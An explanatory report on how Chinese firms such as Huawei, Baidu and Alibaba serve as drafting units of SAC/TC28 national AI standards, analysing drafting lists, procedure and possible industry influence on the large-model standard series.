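# Chinese technology companies as drafters of national AI standards in SAC/TC28

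## How TC28 makes an AI standard and what a drafting unit is

A Chinese national standard is a document of technical requirements that the state issues for use across the country. It may define a term, set a file format or specify how to test a product. Most national standards on artificial intelligence come from one committee, the National Information Technology Standardization Technical Committee (SAC/TC28, or TC28). Companies, universities and state institutes supply the people who draft the text, and the foreword of each published standard lists these organisations as drafting units (起草单位). Companies listed this way include Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, iFlytek and SenseTime. The list shows which organisations took part, but not who wrote which clause or whose proposals the others accepted.

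Nearly all of these standards carry the prefix GB/T, which marks them as recommended. Under Article 2 of the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Standardization Law* (2017), everyone must follow mandatory standards, while the state only encourages the use of recommended ones. AI standards are no longer all voluntary. A 2026 SAC notice put 29 mandatory standards on the work plan, including one on basic safety requirements for AI agent applications.

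Article 7 of the same law says that the state encourages enterprises, social organisations, and educational and research institutions to carry out or take part in standardisation work. Tian Shihong, then head of the state standards body, gave part of the background in an *Explanation of the Draft Revision of the Standardization Law* (2017), saying that the government led too many standards and that the old law left associations and firms too little room to write their own. His complaint was more about association and company standards than about seats in national drafting groups, and Article 7 gives no company a right to such a seat. AI policy has since used stronger language. The *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), issued by the industry ministry (MIIT) and three other agencies, call for "making enterprises the mainstay" and for more than 50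 new national and industry standards by 2026.

### The bodies, from the top down

The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), the market regulator, makes the regulations on standards. The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) approves each project and issues each finished national standard. The law mentions only the State Council's standardisation department, a phrase that covers both bodies, according to *Analysis of the National Standards Management System and Mechanism* (2024), by Che, Du and Pang of the China National Institute of Standardization, a state research institute. The government set up SAC in 2001 to unify scattered standard-setting bodies, according to Gong and Zhang's *China's Evolution in International Standardization*, a background paper for the World Bank.

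SAC leads TC28 jointly with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Che and colleagues estimate that SAC leaves the guidance of about two thirds of its technical committees to a ministry or an industry association. A vice minister of MIIT has chaired TC28 since May 2026, with a SAC official as vice chair, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC 28 Announces New Term at 2026 First Standards Week* (2026). SESEC, the Seconded European Standardization Expert in China, follows Chinese standards work for a European audience. TC28 organises the drafting and reviews the result, but it cannot issue a standard.

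In April 2020 TC28 set up a subcommittee for AI, SAC/TC28/SC42 (Zhao, 2020). It is the Chinese counterpart of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international committee on AI standards, and takes its number from it. Only the Chinese subcommittee prepares GB/T standards. Its first plenary drew more than 70 experts in person and 300 online, and it then had one general working group and four research groups (Wu, 2020). By July 2025 it had 27 working groups, 62 expert members and 602 enterprise members, according to SESEC's *Report on the SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025), and China had published 83 national standards on AI.

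The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a state institute under MIIT, runs the subcommittee's secretariat. A CESI vice president is also secretary-general of TC28. CESI also drafts standards and assesses companies against them.

Two other committees work on AI and keep their own drafting lists. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, covers the security of generative AI services. People more often mistake MIIT/TC01, MIIT's own AI standards committee, for TC28. It dates from late 2024 and has 41 members, including executives from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei and experts from SenseTime and iFlytek, as Feng reported in *Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent execs among Big Tech members*. Its companies overlap with TC28's, but it writes industry standards, which a ministry issues for its own sector. Under SAMR's *Administrative Measures for Industry Standards* (2023),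 a ministry should not make an industry standard where a recommended national standard already exists. According to MIIT's founding plan, the committee's secretariat sits at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), another institute under the ministry. Gong and Zhang mistakenly describe MIIT/TC01 as China's link to the international AI standards work, a role that belongs to TC28's subcommittee.

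### From proposal to published standard

The State Administration for Market Regulation set the rules for making national standards in its *Administrative Measures for National Standards* (2022), in force since March 2023. Che and colleagues divide the process into six stages.

**Proposal.** Any government department, company, association, public institution or citizen may propose a standard, and a company can send its idea straight to TC28. The committee assesses need and feasibility, and its full membership votes. If the vote passes, MIIT reviews the proposal and TC28 applies to SAC. The application must include a draft of the standard, which favours companies that already have test results and a workable text. They can present both before the public knows that the project exists. Once SAC has issued the project plan, the committee normally has 18 months to submit the finished text, which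 can be extended once by up to six months. Che and colleagues therefore want the technical comparisons and tests done before the application goes in.

Companies can also start with an association standard, which an industry association issues without the state, and then seek to convert it into a national one. SAC's notice of January 2026 scheduled 76 such conversions. The first on the list belongs to TC28, though it concerns short-range wireless communication, not AI. SAC allowed six months for it and named the drafting units in the plan, starting with Huawei, CAICT and CESI, in that order, followed by some twenty others.

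SAC decides whether to approve a project. A specialist review institution first assesses the application, and SAC then posts the project online for at least 30 days of public comment. The notice usually lists the proposed drafting units. A company that first learns of the project from the notice can object to it, or see which organisations to approach if it wants to join.

**Drafting.** TC28 must set up a drafting group that is "professional and broadly representative" and register it with SAC. At this stage, the drafting units produce a draft for comment and a drafting explanation (编制说明), which records where the project came from, the basis for the main provisions, any test results and how the group handled serious disagreements. In the AI subcommittee, much of the discussion takes place in the working groups, the standing groups that prepare standards on one subject. SESEC's *SAC/SC42(Artificial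 Intelligence) Second Standards Week in December 2025* reports that twelve of them met during the event, which had over 400 participants. SESEC's observers noted that at the July 2025 meetings, members of the Intelligent Computing Working Group disagreed even over the titles of standards and whether certain technical specifications belonged in them.

**Public comment.** The committee publishes the draft and the explanation for at least 60 days and sends the draft to all its members. Anyone may respond, including companies outside the drafting group, but the drafting group is the first to review the comments on its own text. It marks each one as accepted, partly accepted or rejected, and gives reasons for rejections.

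**Expert review.** The committee reviews the revised draft at a meeting, in person or online; the 2022 rules ended review by correspondence. Che and colleagues explain that the sentence "Drafters shall not undertake technical review", in the English translation of Article 29, applies only where no technical committee exists and an ad hoc group of at least 15 experts does the review. A TC28 member who helped to draft a standard must therefore take part in the review and vote on it. Only committee members can vote, so most of the 602 enterprise members presumably cannot, and a company with both a drafter and a committee seat holds a stronger position than one with only a drafter.

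TC28 assembles the final draft, the explanation and its responses to comments, and MIIT checks the file. SAC's review institution then examines the procedure, the handling of serious objections and compliance with fair competition rules. SAC approves, numbers and announces the standard. Companies have no formal part in this decision. A recommended standard usually takes effect six months after publication.

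The 18-month limit is short compared with the time past projects have taken. Two of the subcommittee's earliest projects, on knowledge graphs and on computing resources for AI platforms, have project numbers from 2019 and became standards in 2022. For technology that is still changing, committees can instead prepare a guidance document (prefix GB/Z). In July 2025, a group of 15 technical committees planned to finish three guidance documents on AI models for industry within nine months.

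### What the foreword contains

A standard's foreword lists the companies that drafted it. The foreword follows a template in GB/T 1.1, the national standard on how to write standards. It also gives the body that proposed the standard and the committee that administers it (归口). In the AI subcommittee's field, both are typically TC28.

It also carries a notice that some of the content may involve patents and that the issuing body takes no responsibility for identifying them. This is stock wording and does not indicate that a patent exists. The *Interim Provisions on National Standards Involving Patents* require organisations and individuals who take part in a standard to disclose, as early as possible, any patent they own or know of that anyone implementing the standard would have to use. Where patents are or may be involved, SAC must publish the full draft and the known patent information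 for 30 days before approval.

The foreword then lists the drafting units, which are organisations, and separately the drafters (起草人), who are individuals. GB/T 45288.2, the part of the large-model series on evaluation, is one example. The foreword does not show which organisation employs each drafter, or which clauses any person or organisation worked on.

There is little official basis for the common assumption that the first drafting unit listed in a standard led the project. SAMR's Measures of 2022 have no article on the order of names, and Che and colleagues do not discuss it. The order could reflect the amount of work, the committee's judgement or a bargain among the participants. SAMR's *Division of Key Tasks for Implementing the Standardization Reform Plan* (2019) included a reform of how recommended standards credit their drafters, in the same item that ordered new rules for national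 standards. Those rules became the Measures of 2022, which do not cover how drafters are credited. CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* (2021), which is not a standard, lists its contributing institutions "in no particular order", although CESI comes first.

Some drafting units are listed from the project notice onwards, and others can join when the committee forms the drafting group, whose composition is the committee's responsibility. Neither the Measures nor Che and colleagues specify a minimum contribution for being listed, or whether a drafting unit pays for its place or receives money for its work. A company that wrote half the text may therefore be listed in the same way as one that sent an engineer to a few meetings.

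### Why companies want to be named

The most practical reason for a company to join a drafting group is that it sees the planned requirements and test methods well before the public draft and can begin to adapt its products. It can also warn the other members when a requirement would be costly to meet. Device makers and their customers both use these meetings. SESEC's *Summary of China's SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026) describes sessions where iFlytek, Huawei's device business and two other manufacturers gave feedback on products such as smart watches and learning devices. The bank ICBC was among the organisations that reviewed documents on how AI agents connect to each other.

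Early knowledge of a voluntary standard is more useful when the standard becomes hard to avoid. SAMR's Measures encourage the use of recommended standards in government procurement, so a GB/T text can appear in a tender. SESEC (2026) describes an "established pattern" in which voluntary standards become de facto conditions of market access, and points to a recent standard for which CESI had announced pilot assessments in the software, internet, finance and defence sectors. SESEC's account is partly a forecast, written to alert European companies. Still, a supplier whose customers may soon ask for an assessment has good reason to want to help draft the criteria.

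The other attraction is reputation, which the state adds to with prizes. Under SAMR's (2020) terms for that year's China Standards Innovation Contribution Award, a first prize could honour up to ten organisations and 15 individuals for one standard, a second prize seven and ten, and a third prize five and eight. Only standards in use for at least two years qualified. Some standards list more than twenty drafting units, too many to share even a first prize, which is one reason for a company to care about a prominent place on the list.

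Local governments also pay grants to companies that help draft national standards, and some buyers give these companies extra points when scoring tenders. Amounts and conditions vary by government and buyer, so no single figure describes the incentive. A grant may well decide whether a start-up can spare an engineer for a year of meetings. It is less likely to influence Huawei or Tencent, for which the content of the standard should matter far more.

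## Which companies, universities and institutes the lists name

Drafting lists can be very long, so a prominent place on one is hard to get. The foreword of the Standardization Administration of China's *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model—Part 2* (GB/T 45288.2, 2025) names 77 drafting units and 120 individual drafters. The standard describes how to test large AI models, such as those behind chatbots.

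### The 77 units of the large-model testing standard

About 57 of the 77 units are companies, including state-owned ones. The others are eight universities, ten public research bodies, one trade association (the Shanghai AI Industry Association) and the state broadcaster.

CESI ranks first, followed by the Shanghai AI Innovation Center and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS). The highest-ranked company is Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay, in fourth place. Beihang University and Tsinghua University come next. Hangzhou Lianhui Technology (7th) and China Railway Construction Corporation (8th) rank ahead of six companies with a much higher profile in AI: Baidu (9th), Huawei Cloud, SenseTime, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent (13th to 16th), and iFlytek (22nd).

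The difference between 9th and 22nd place may mean something, but places near the bottom of the list mostly do not. Of the 40 units from the 38th onwards, 29 are in alphabetical order by the romanised spelling of their Chinese names. Siemens China is 70th because its Chinese name, Ximenzi, comes just after that of Northwestern Polytechnical University (Xibei). The other 11 units interrupt the sequence at irregular points, perhaps because they joined late. All six technology companies are in the upper part of the list, where the order is not alphabetical.

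Many of the companies near the top use AI but do not sell it as their main business. China Southern Power Grid is 10th, the research institute of China Mobile 11th and the IT branch of China Energy Investment, a coal and power group, 12th. Including the railway builder, four of the first 12 names are large state-owned companies, and three are other companies (Ant, Lianhui and Baidu). Further down are a railway design institute, the China Electric Power Research Institute and Kunlun Digital Technology, from the oil industry. Their presence makes sense because the standard is meant for buyers and users of large models as well as developers. A power company choosing between models has an interest in how the tests work, which may differ from the seller's interest.

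The other companies include chip designers (Enflame, Iluvatar CoreX), appliance and phone makers (Hisense, Haier, Changhong, Xiaomi), surveillance camera makers (Hikvision, Dahua), an online bank, a consumer lender and a tutoring company. A Beijing software-testing company is 43rd. Siemens China is the only foreign group.

Three of China's best-known developers of large models are not among the drafting units of the national standard for testing such models. They are DeepSeek, Moonshot (the developer of the Kimi chatbot) and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Zhipu, the Beijing company that develops the GLM models, is listed 20th, and Baichuan, a start-up founded in 2023, is 27th. Age and size do not explain the pattern, since Baichuan is as young as DeepSeek and Moonshot, and ByteDance is one of the largest technology companies in the country. DeepSeek and Moonshot may have been too small or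 too busy to send people to drafting meetings, and any of the three absent companies may not have applied or may have seen little benefit in it.

### How the counting rule changes the picture

Each entry on the list is a legal entity, so a large group can appear several times. Inspur, which makes servers and cloud software, has four entries: Inspur Cloud (21st), Inspur Electronic Information (54th), Inspur Software Technology (55th) and the Shandong Inspur Science Research Institute (60th). China Mobile, China Telecom and China Southern Power Grid have three each. Counting these four groups once each reduces the list from 77 units to 68, and the number of companies from 57 to 48.

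Inspur and the state-owned networks each have more entries than any of the six technology companies. These four groups have 13 entries in total. The six companies have seven, one each plus T-Head, Alibaba's chip designer, in 58th place. Inspur has four times as many entries as Baidu, but that doesn't mean it did four times as much work. Subsidiaries bid for contracts and apply for grants under their own names, so a group has good reason to have several of them listed, even if one team does the work for all.

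Alibaba is the hardest company to rank because it owns a large minority stake in Ant. Its cloud company is 15th, behind Baidu, Huawei and SenseTime, but the group holds the highest place of any company if Ant is counted as part of it.

The count of companies and research institutes also depends on how they are classified. Six of the 57 companies have "research institute" in their names, including the research arms of China Mobile and China Telecom and the China Electric Power Research Institute, which is legally a limited company. Sorting by name instead of legal form gives 51 companies and 16 research bodies. This lowers the companies' share of the list from 74% to 66%, which is still a clear majority.

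### Five lists compared

This list can be compared with the lists in four SAC standards. Two of the standards belong to the same series. *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model—Part 1* (2025) sets general requirements for large models, and *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model—Part 3* (2025) grades the services that companies build around them. The other two are older and more basic. *Information technology—Artificial intelligence—Terminology* (2022) defines the field's common terms, and *Information technology—Artificial intelligence—Platform computing resource specification* (2022) covers the servers, accelerator cards and virtual resources that AI platforms run on.

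These four lists are less certain than the one for Part 2 because they come from machine translations on ChineseStandard.net, a commercial seller of standards. The translations garble some company names. The one for Part 3 lists a Shanghai company twice, and the one for Part 1 breaks off after 14 names. The totals below count the repeated company once and could still be off by one or two.

| Standard | Units | First three | Baidu | Huawei | Alibaba | Tencent | iFlytek | SenseTime |
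|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large models, Part 1: general requirements (GB/T 45288.1-2025) | At least 14 | CESI, Shanghai AI Innovation Center, Huawei Cloud | 8 | 3 | Not in first 14 | Not in first 14 | Not in first 14 | Not in first 14 |
| Large models, Part 2: testing (GB/T 45288.2-2025) | 77 | CESI, Shanghai AI Innovation Center, CAS Institute of Automation | 9 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 22 | 14 |
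| Large models, Part 3: service maturity (GB/T 45288.3-2025) | 51 | CESI, Huawei, Inspur Cloud | 7 | 2 and 5 | 16 | 8 | 43 | 41 |
| AI terminology (GB/T 41867-2022) | 50 | CESI, Huawei, Shandong Computing Center | 11 | 2 | Absent | Absent | Absent | 24 |
| AI computing resources (GB/T 42018-2022) | 18 | CESI, Huawei, Yitu | Absent | 2 | Absent | Absent | Absent | 8 |

CESI is first on all five lists. Huawei is second on three, and its cloud company seems to be third on Part 1, but Huawei is only 13th on the testing standard. Baidu is between 7th and 11th wherever it appears. Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek are not on either of the 2022 lists.

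Tencent and iFlytek, though absent in 2022, were involved in AI standardisation before large models arrived. Both were among the 57 institutions that contributed to CESI's 2021 white paper on the subject, as was Ant, though not Alibaba itself. A company can take part in the subcommittee's general work without helping to draft a particular standard.

Part 1 and Part 2 came out on the same day, and many of the same organisations drafted both. All 14 names in the translation of Part 1 are also on the list for Part 2, but in a different order. Huawei Cloud goes from 3rd to 13th, and Zhongguancun Laboratory, a research body in Beijing, from 7th to 29th. If the order depended only on the organisations' size or prestige, it should have been much the same on both lists. Something specific to each document must have affected it, whether the work each organisation did on that part or separate bargaining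 over each list.

The lists give mixed evidence that companies rank higher on standards in their own lines of business. Huawei makes AI chips and servers, and it is second on the standard for computing resources. But it is also second on terminology, where hardware gives it no special advantage, so its high place may have more to do with its general commitment to standards work. Part 3, which assesses the kind of services that cloud companies sell, gives the idea a little more support. Huawei, Inspur Cloud and Tencent all rank higher there than on the testing standard, while SenseTime and iFlytek fall to 41st and 43rd. Alibaba Cloud also sells these services, however, and is only 16th, one place lower than on the testing standard, although the list is much shorter.

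The obvious test would be a speech standard for iFlytek, which built its business on speech recognition, and a face recognition standard for SenseTime. None of the five standards deals mainly with either subject. On this evidence, the idea is plausible for Huawei and unproven for the others.

The length of the lists matters when comparing places. SenseTime is relatively higher on the testing standard, where it is 14th of 77 and in the top fifth, than on computing resources, where it is 8th of 18 and near the middle.

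Universities and state research bodies appear on all five lists. Tsinghua is on every list except the one for computing resources, where the universities are Northwestern Polytechnical University and the National University of Defense Technology, a military institution. The terminology standard has the widest range of public bodies among its drafting units, including a medical university, the national institute for food and drug control, and the data office of a district government in Hangzhou.

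The lists name few foreign companies. The Chinese subsidiaries of Mitsubishi Electric and Intel are two of the 18 units listed for the computing resources standard, and IBM China is 18th of the 50 for terminology. Siemens China is one of 77 for the testing standard, and the list for Part 3 has no recognisable foreign company. The foreign share falls from list to list, but four standards on different subjects are too few to show a trend. Foreign hardware makers may care more about a standard for servers than about one for Chinese chatbots.

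Six organisations or groups are on all four complete lists: CESI, Huawei, Inspur, SenseTime, Hikvision and Northwestern Polytechnical University. The individual drafters Dong Jian, Bao Wei, Xu Yang, Ma Shanshan, Ma Chenghao and Zhao Chunhao also appear on all four, and the same six names are among the contributors to CESI's 2021 white paper. Different people can share a romanised Chinese name, but it seems likely that a handful of people have worked on one AI standard after another while the companies involved changed.

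### Network studies of drafting units

In *Structure and Evolution of the Enterprise Technological Innovation Network*, Xiong, Wang and Sun (2023) used drafting lists on a much larger scale to study Chinese manufacturing. They treated two organisations as linked when both appeared in the drafting list of the same standard. They selected 4,514 manufacturing standards (4,150 recommended and 364 mandatory) from the records of 51,872 national standards up to 2018. They used a single name for each organisation that had changed its name, sorted the organisations into companies, research institutes, universities and government bodies, and compared four periods between 1978 and 2018.

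The share of recommended standards with more than one drafting organisation rose from 16% in 1978 to 1989 to 84% in 2010 to 2018. Between the same two periods, the number of organisations in the network of recommended standards grew from 178 to 3,701. Companies rose from around 40% of these organisations to 73%, while research institutes fell from around 40% to 11%.

The large-model testing standard has nearly the same mix, with 74% companies and 13% public research bodies. The two sets of figures are not quite comparable, because Xiong and colleagues sorted organisations by name and counted each one once across thousands of standards. Sorting the testing standard's organisations by name gives 66% companies and 21% public research bodies. By either method, companies make up about two thirds or more of the units listed, and that share is not specific to AI.

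Xiong and colleagues ranked the organisations by three measures of centrality: how many others each was directly linked to, how often it lay on the shortest path between two others, and how short its own paths to the rest of the network were. Companies took over the leading places in mandatory standards. In recommended standards, which include nearly all AI standards, research institutes still held more of the top 15 places than companies on all three measures, even though companies were numerous.

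They also calculated a score for how close each organisation was to the core of the network. From 2000 to 2009, CESI was the only one in recommended standards to pass their threshold. In the following period, it had links to many organisations but relatively few repeated links with each. One would expect this pattern from an institute that organises drafting across a wide field and works with different companies on each standard, and it fits CESI's first place on all five AI lists.

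Some of the other results look odd. From 2010 to 2018, the core of the recommended network consisted of Southwest University in Chongqing, with a score of 1, and an institute for industrial instruments, with 0.027. One university is unlikely to have been at the centre of Chinese manufacturing standards, so the score probably reflects a dense cluster of standards that the same organisations drafted together.

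Long lists can also carry too much weight in a network study of AI standards. If every pair of units on a list counts as a link, the 18 units of the computing resources standard produce 153 links and the 77 of the testing standard produce 2,926. The testing standard then has about 19 times the weight, although most of its 77 units may never have worked closely with each other. The study would have to correct for this, or the large-model series would dominate the results.

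Xiong and colleagues also interpret some of their measures as showing an organisation's ability to control other organisations and the flow of resources. Their data cannot support that interpretation, because a link means only that two names appeared in the same foreword. The data also end in 2018, two years before the AI subcommittee existed.

Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the lists in Chinese environmental health standards to suggest new partnerships between drafting units. In *An Integrated Method for Cooperation Prediction in Complex Standard Networks*, they combined the record of which units had drafted standards together with data on which standards cite each other and how similar their texts are. They then used a neural network to predict which pairs of units were likely to cooperate, and they present the method as a tool for technical committees.

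Yi and colleagues built their tool because, they say, committees rely on social relations and judgement from experience, which makes it hard to spot suitable partners. They assumed this about committees in general and did not test it. If TC28 works the same way, organisations that its members already know would have an advantage in getting onto the next list, and a newcomer such as DeepSeek would have to make itself known first.

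## How drafting firms can shape what a standard says

A company that leads a drafting group has more chances than other members to shape the text, because it helps decide what the group discusses and may supply the first draft. Companies can also affect which standards TC28 takes up and how a standard defines and tests its subject, and they may benefit when CESI later tests products against the standard. Each of these has documented cases in TC28's AI work, though the cases mostly show that a company had the opportunity to shape the text, not how the text changed as a result.

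### Leading the drafting group

Work on national standards for large models began in May 2023, and in July the organisers announced a task force to draft them. According to Wang (2023), in *Large scale model testing standard set for China*, the Shanghai AI Innovation Center headed it, with Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, iFlytek, the security company 360, Huawei Cloud and China Mobile as joint leaders. Liao (2023) reported in *Baidu, Huawei, and Alibaba to Spearhead China's Effort to Draw Up LLM Standards* that the leaders' duties included suggesting research themes in hardware and software, key technologies and industrial applications. They therefore had a formal say in the subject matter from an early stage. Liao's headline names only three companies as leaders and omits the Shanghai centre.

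All six joint leaders of the task force, or companies in their groups, were later listed as drafting units of the testing standard, GB/T 45288.2. Ant is listed ahead of all of them but had no leading role in the task force, so a high position on the list doesn't reliably show who led the work.

The standards came from the AI subcommittee's Model and Algorithm Working Group. An undated SESEC profile lists Wu Wenjun of Beihang University as the group's leader, with Ma Yanjun of Baidu and Mei Jingqing of Megvii, a face recognition company, as deputies. At the time, the group was also working on standards for deep learning frameworks, the software developers use to build and train models. Baidu makes one of these frameworks, PaddlePaddle, so a Baidu employee helped run the group that was writing requirements for a type of product Baidu makes. But the leader was an academic, and a deputy may do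 little more than chair some meetings.

The Basic Standards Working Group handles terminology. SESEC lists CESI as the group's leader, and Tang Jie of Tsinghua University and Liu Haijun of the telecoms company ZTE as deputies. Huawei has held none of these posts but is second on the drafting list of the terminology standard.

In August 2020, SenseTime was the lead company in a national standards group on face recognition and had started a project on technical requirements, according to Zhu (2020) in *SenseTime, Along with Huawei and Tencent, Joins the 'AI Committee'*. A company that starts a project usually has a good idea of what it wants the standard to contain. Zhu's report dates from the beginning of the work, however, so it does not show which of SenseTime's ideas were kept.

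The best evidence of a company writing a draft comes from December 2025. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) describes a meeting on a proposed national standard for managing the risks of generative AI, whose main drafters came from Alibaba Cloud. They were contributing to an international document on the same subject, ISO/IEC TS 25568, and had borrowed its framework for the Chinese draft. An Alibaba Cloud expert told the meeting that the technical content would differ substantially to suit conditions in China. Most of the Chinese experts liked the proposal, and many wanted to publish it before the international version. Alibaba Cloud had therefore chosen the starting text and was deciding which parts to change, though other members could still rewrite the result.

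Huawei and Alibaba Cloud were also leading work on a maturity model that grades how well a company uses AI, including its strategy, resources and management. Both sell cloud services that a customer might buy to reach a higher grade, so they have a commercial interest in what each grade requires.

### Choosing what to standardise

A company can gain a lot just from having a standard on its subject, whatever the details. CESI's *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025) describes how the institute looked for new subjects in early 2025. Anyone could make a suggestion, and CESI had gathered 187 by January. In February it held a closed-door seminar with only 20 organisations, which it does not name. They included chip makers, model developers, telecoms operators, and steel and power companies. In March it met 12 technical committees and 13 large state-owned enterprises.

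One of the subcommittee's priorities is to make Chinese chips work with AI software. Developers usually write a model in a framework such as Google's TensorFlow or Meta's PyTorch, which breaks the model into basic calculations called operators. Each operator needs code that runs on the particular chip. Much of this code was written for NVIDIA's chips, so another chip maker has to adapt its product to every framework its customers use. Five chips and four frameworks need 20 adaptations. With a common interface, nine would be enough, one for each chip and each framework.

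CESI presents this work as an answer to the "ecosystem monopoly" of NVIDIA with TensorFlow and PyTorch. Huawei, which makes AI chips and the MindSpore framework, could benefit, as could Baidu, which makes the PaddlePaddle framework, and smaller chip designers such as Enflame. Their interests partly differ, because a common interface would help Huawei win customers from NVIDIA but would also help smaller chip designers win customers from Huawei.

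*The Plenary Meeting of SAC/TC28/SC42 Artificial Intelligence* (SESEC, 2023) attributes the priority to China's wider campaign for domestically produced chips, servers and frameworks, which is enough to explain it without lobbying. Companies probably had more influence over the individual projects than over the decision to have such a programme.

A workshop of more than 80 experts from 50 organisations reviewed ten of these projects in Beijing in April 2026. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) names Inspur, the chip designers Enflame and Biren, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, as key participants. The academy led the drafting of several of the ten, and the three companies may have led others. Seven of the projects were guidance documents, two were recommended national standards and one was an industry standard.

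Even the scope of such a document can matter to a company. One draft, on training a model with several kinds of AI chip at once, covers clusters that combine chips from different makers but not clusters that combine different models from the same maker. It therefore helps a small chip maker trying to sell to a data centre that mostly uses another maker's chips, but not a company that wants to connect its older chips to its newer ones. The limit also has a technical reason, which is that chips from different makers are harder to combine.

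Drafters don't always get what they want. Another draft proposed a single programming model for different types of chip, and the response was overwhelmingly negative because many major chip makers could not meet its requirements. SESEC does not identify the critics or report what the drafters did next. If the drafters lower the requirements, the final standard will partly reflect what the weaker manufacturers can do, and comparing it with the draft would show this.

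Similar work goes on elsewhere in TC28. According to SESEC, representatives of Huawei, ZTE and the chip designer Moore Threads joined a June 2026 meeting on CLink, a planned set of common rules for high-speed connections between processors. An MIIT official also attended. Drafting had only just begun on some parts, the stage at which a company with a working product can contribute and benefit most.

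### Who benefits from the large-model standards

The published text of GB/T 45288 is a better place to look for signs of influence. In Part 1, the Standardization Administration of China defines a large model as a deep learning model with a complex architecture, trained on a large amount of data, that can handle complex tasks and generalise to some extent. It gives no size in the definition, but adds in a note that a large model "generally" has at least 100 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and that this figure depends on the model's function and the type of data it handles.

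This is a low threshold. The smaller version of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, has 110 million parameters and would meet it, while the largest models now have thousands of times as many. The low figure suits companies that make small models for phones, and power or railway companies that build their own specialised models, because they can all call their products large models. No drafting unit that builds large models had much reason to object. But the definition also has to cover image and sound models, which are often much smaller than text models, and this alone could explain the figure.

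The same note contains a piece of theory. It states that for a fully trained model, the logarithm of the number of parameters (N) is proportional to the logarithm of the amount of training data (D):

log N = k log D, or N = Dᵏ

Researchers call such relationships scaling laws. It is hard to see how any company would benefit from having one in a definition, and this one probably came from the academic literature.

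Definitions in a national standard can spread to other documents. The Internet Society of China lists Parts 1 and 3 among the documents needed to apply its 2025 standard on large models for government use. A supplier that influenced a definition in those parts could therefore benefit again when it sells to a government office.

Part 2 covers testing. The Standardization Administration of China describes 46 tasks in it, 30 for understanding and 16 for generating content, and divides most of them into basic and enhanced tasks. For a text model, the basic tasks include classifying and summarising text, answering questions, translating and holding a conversation. Mathematics, programming and understanding long documents are enhanced tasks.

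This division suits a company whose chatbot is good in general but weak at mathematics or code. It is less helpful to a developer such as DeepSeek, which is known for both and is not on the drafting list. According to Part 2, the division is based on how widely useful each ability is and on the main features of products in the industry. The second criterion favours products that already existed, many of them made by the drafting units. But basing a test on existing products is also normal, and work on the standard began in 2023, when far fewer models were good at mathematics.

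Image tasks include recognising abnormal behaviour, such as a person falling or suddenly running, which the text calls particularly important for security monitoring. The drafting units include SenseTime and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. But academic researchers had studied such tasks for years, so the companies may not have been the ones who proposed them.

The treatment of speech is evidence that companies do not simply write the rules for themselves. Part 2 describes tests for speech recognition, speech synthesis and speech translation, but none of them is in the table that testers must use to select their tasks. The speech specialist iFlytek, which jointly led the task force, either did not try to get these tests into the table or did not succeed. The omission may have been an oversight, or the group may have wanted to leave speech to a separate document, which the subcommittee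 has since started.

Testers must use at least 200 items for each ability and average the results of three runs. Averaging reduces the effect of random variation in a model's answers, but it does nothing about the luck of which questions the testers chose. If a model answers 80% of 200 questions correctly, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.055

or about 5.5 percentage points either way. A model that is a few points behind the leader on one ability may therefore look just as good. This suits companies close behind the leader, and it also keeps the test affordable for everyone. Since 200 is only a minimum, a careful tester can use more.

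Some scoring is automatic. Testers calculate the share of correct answers for many tasks, and for translation they use BLEU, which measures how closely the output matches a reference translation. People score most of the generated content, giving each answer an overall score from 1 to 5 and then separate scores for relevance, completeness, usefulness, coherence, consistency, following instructions, truthfulness and harmfulness. On the harmfulness scale, 5 is the safest score and goes to a model that refuses every potentially harmful request. Raters must treat content as harmful if it does not conform to China's core socialist values, or if it is violent, biased or illegal.

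Under Part 2, a model is supposed to pass the basic tests before it takes the enhanced ones, but the standard sets no pass mark for any of the tests. It also calls for weighted averages of the human scores without giving the weights, and a low harmfulness score does not automatically fail a model. In Part 3, which grades large-model services, the Standardization Administration of China does set maturity levels, weights for the areas that assessors examine, and a method for turning scores into a level.

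The lack of a pass mark suits any developer worried about failing, but it could also be the only thing that 77 drafting units with very different products could agree on. The long list of tasks also suggests compromise, because a large group finds it easier to add each member's favourite test than to reject one. Some of the other content, including BLEU and the other formulas, comes from academic research, although Part 2 names no academic benchmark and has people score generated programs, which researchers usually test by running them. With several possible explanations, the text alone cannot show that a particular company got what it wanted.

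### Testing products after publication

For many buyers, CESI decides what counts as a pass. It is the first-named drafting unit of all three parts and has built a testing system called LMBench around the series and other standards. By July 2025 it had tested language models from ten organisations for state-owned enterprises and used the results to draw up a "whitelist". CESI names five of the ten organisations (Alibaba, Inspur, Baidu, Zhipu and China Mobile), and all five are drafting units of Part 2.

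Besides their head start on the test, drafting units may already know the people who run it. But CESI also has reasons to keep its tests credible, since state-owned companies rely on them to choose products. At the time, it was helping the oil company Sinopec and the grid operators State Grid and China Southern Power Grid select models. China Southern Power Grid is also a drafting unit of Part 2, so one of these buyers helped shape the test. There is no evidence that CESI gave drafting units better marks. Checking this would require the names of the other five organisations and of any that failed.

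CESI was assessing large models more than a year before SAC issued GB/T 45288. By early January 2024, models from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and 360 had become the first to pass its "large model standard compliance assessment", according to The Decoder's *China releases first four politically approved language models*. The assessment covered general ability as well as safety, although the headline makes it sound like political censorship. Three of the four companies were joint leaders of the task force that was still drafting the standard. CESI must have used a draft or its own criteria, and what it learned from these products could have affected the final text.

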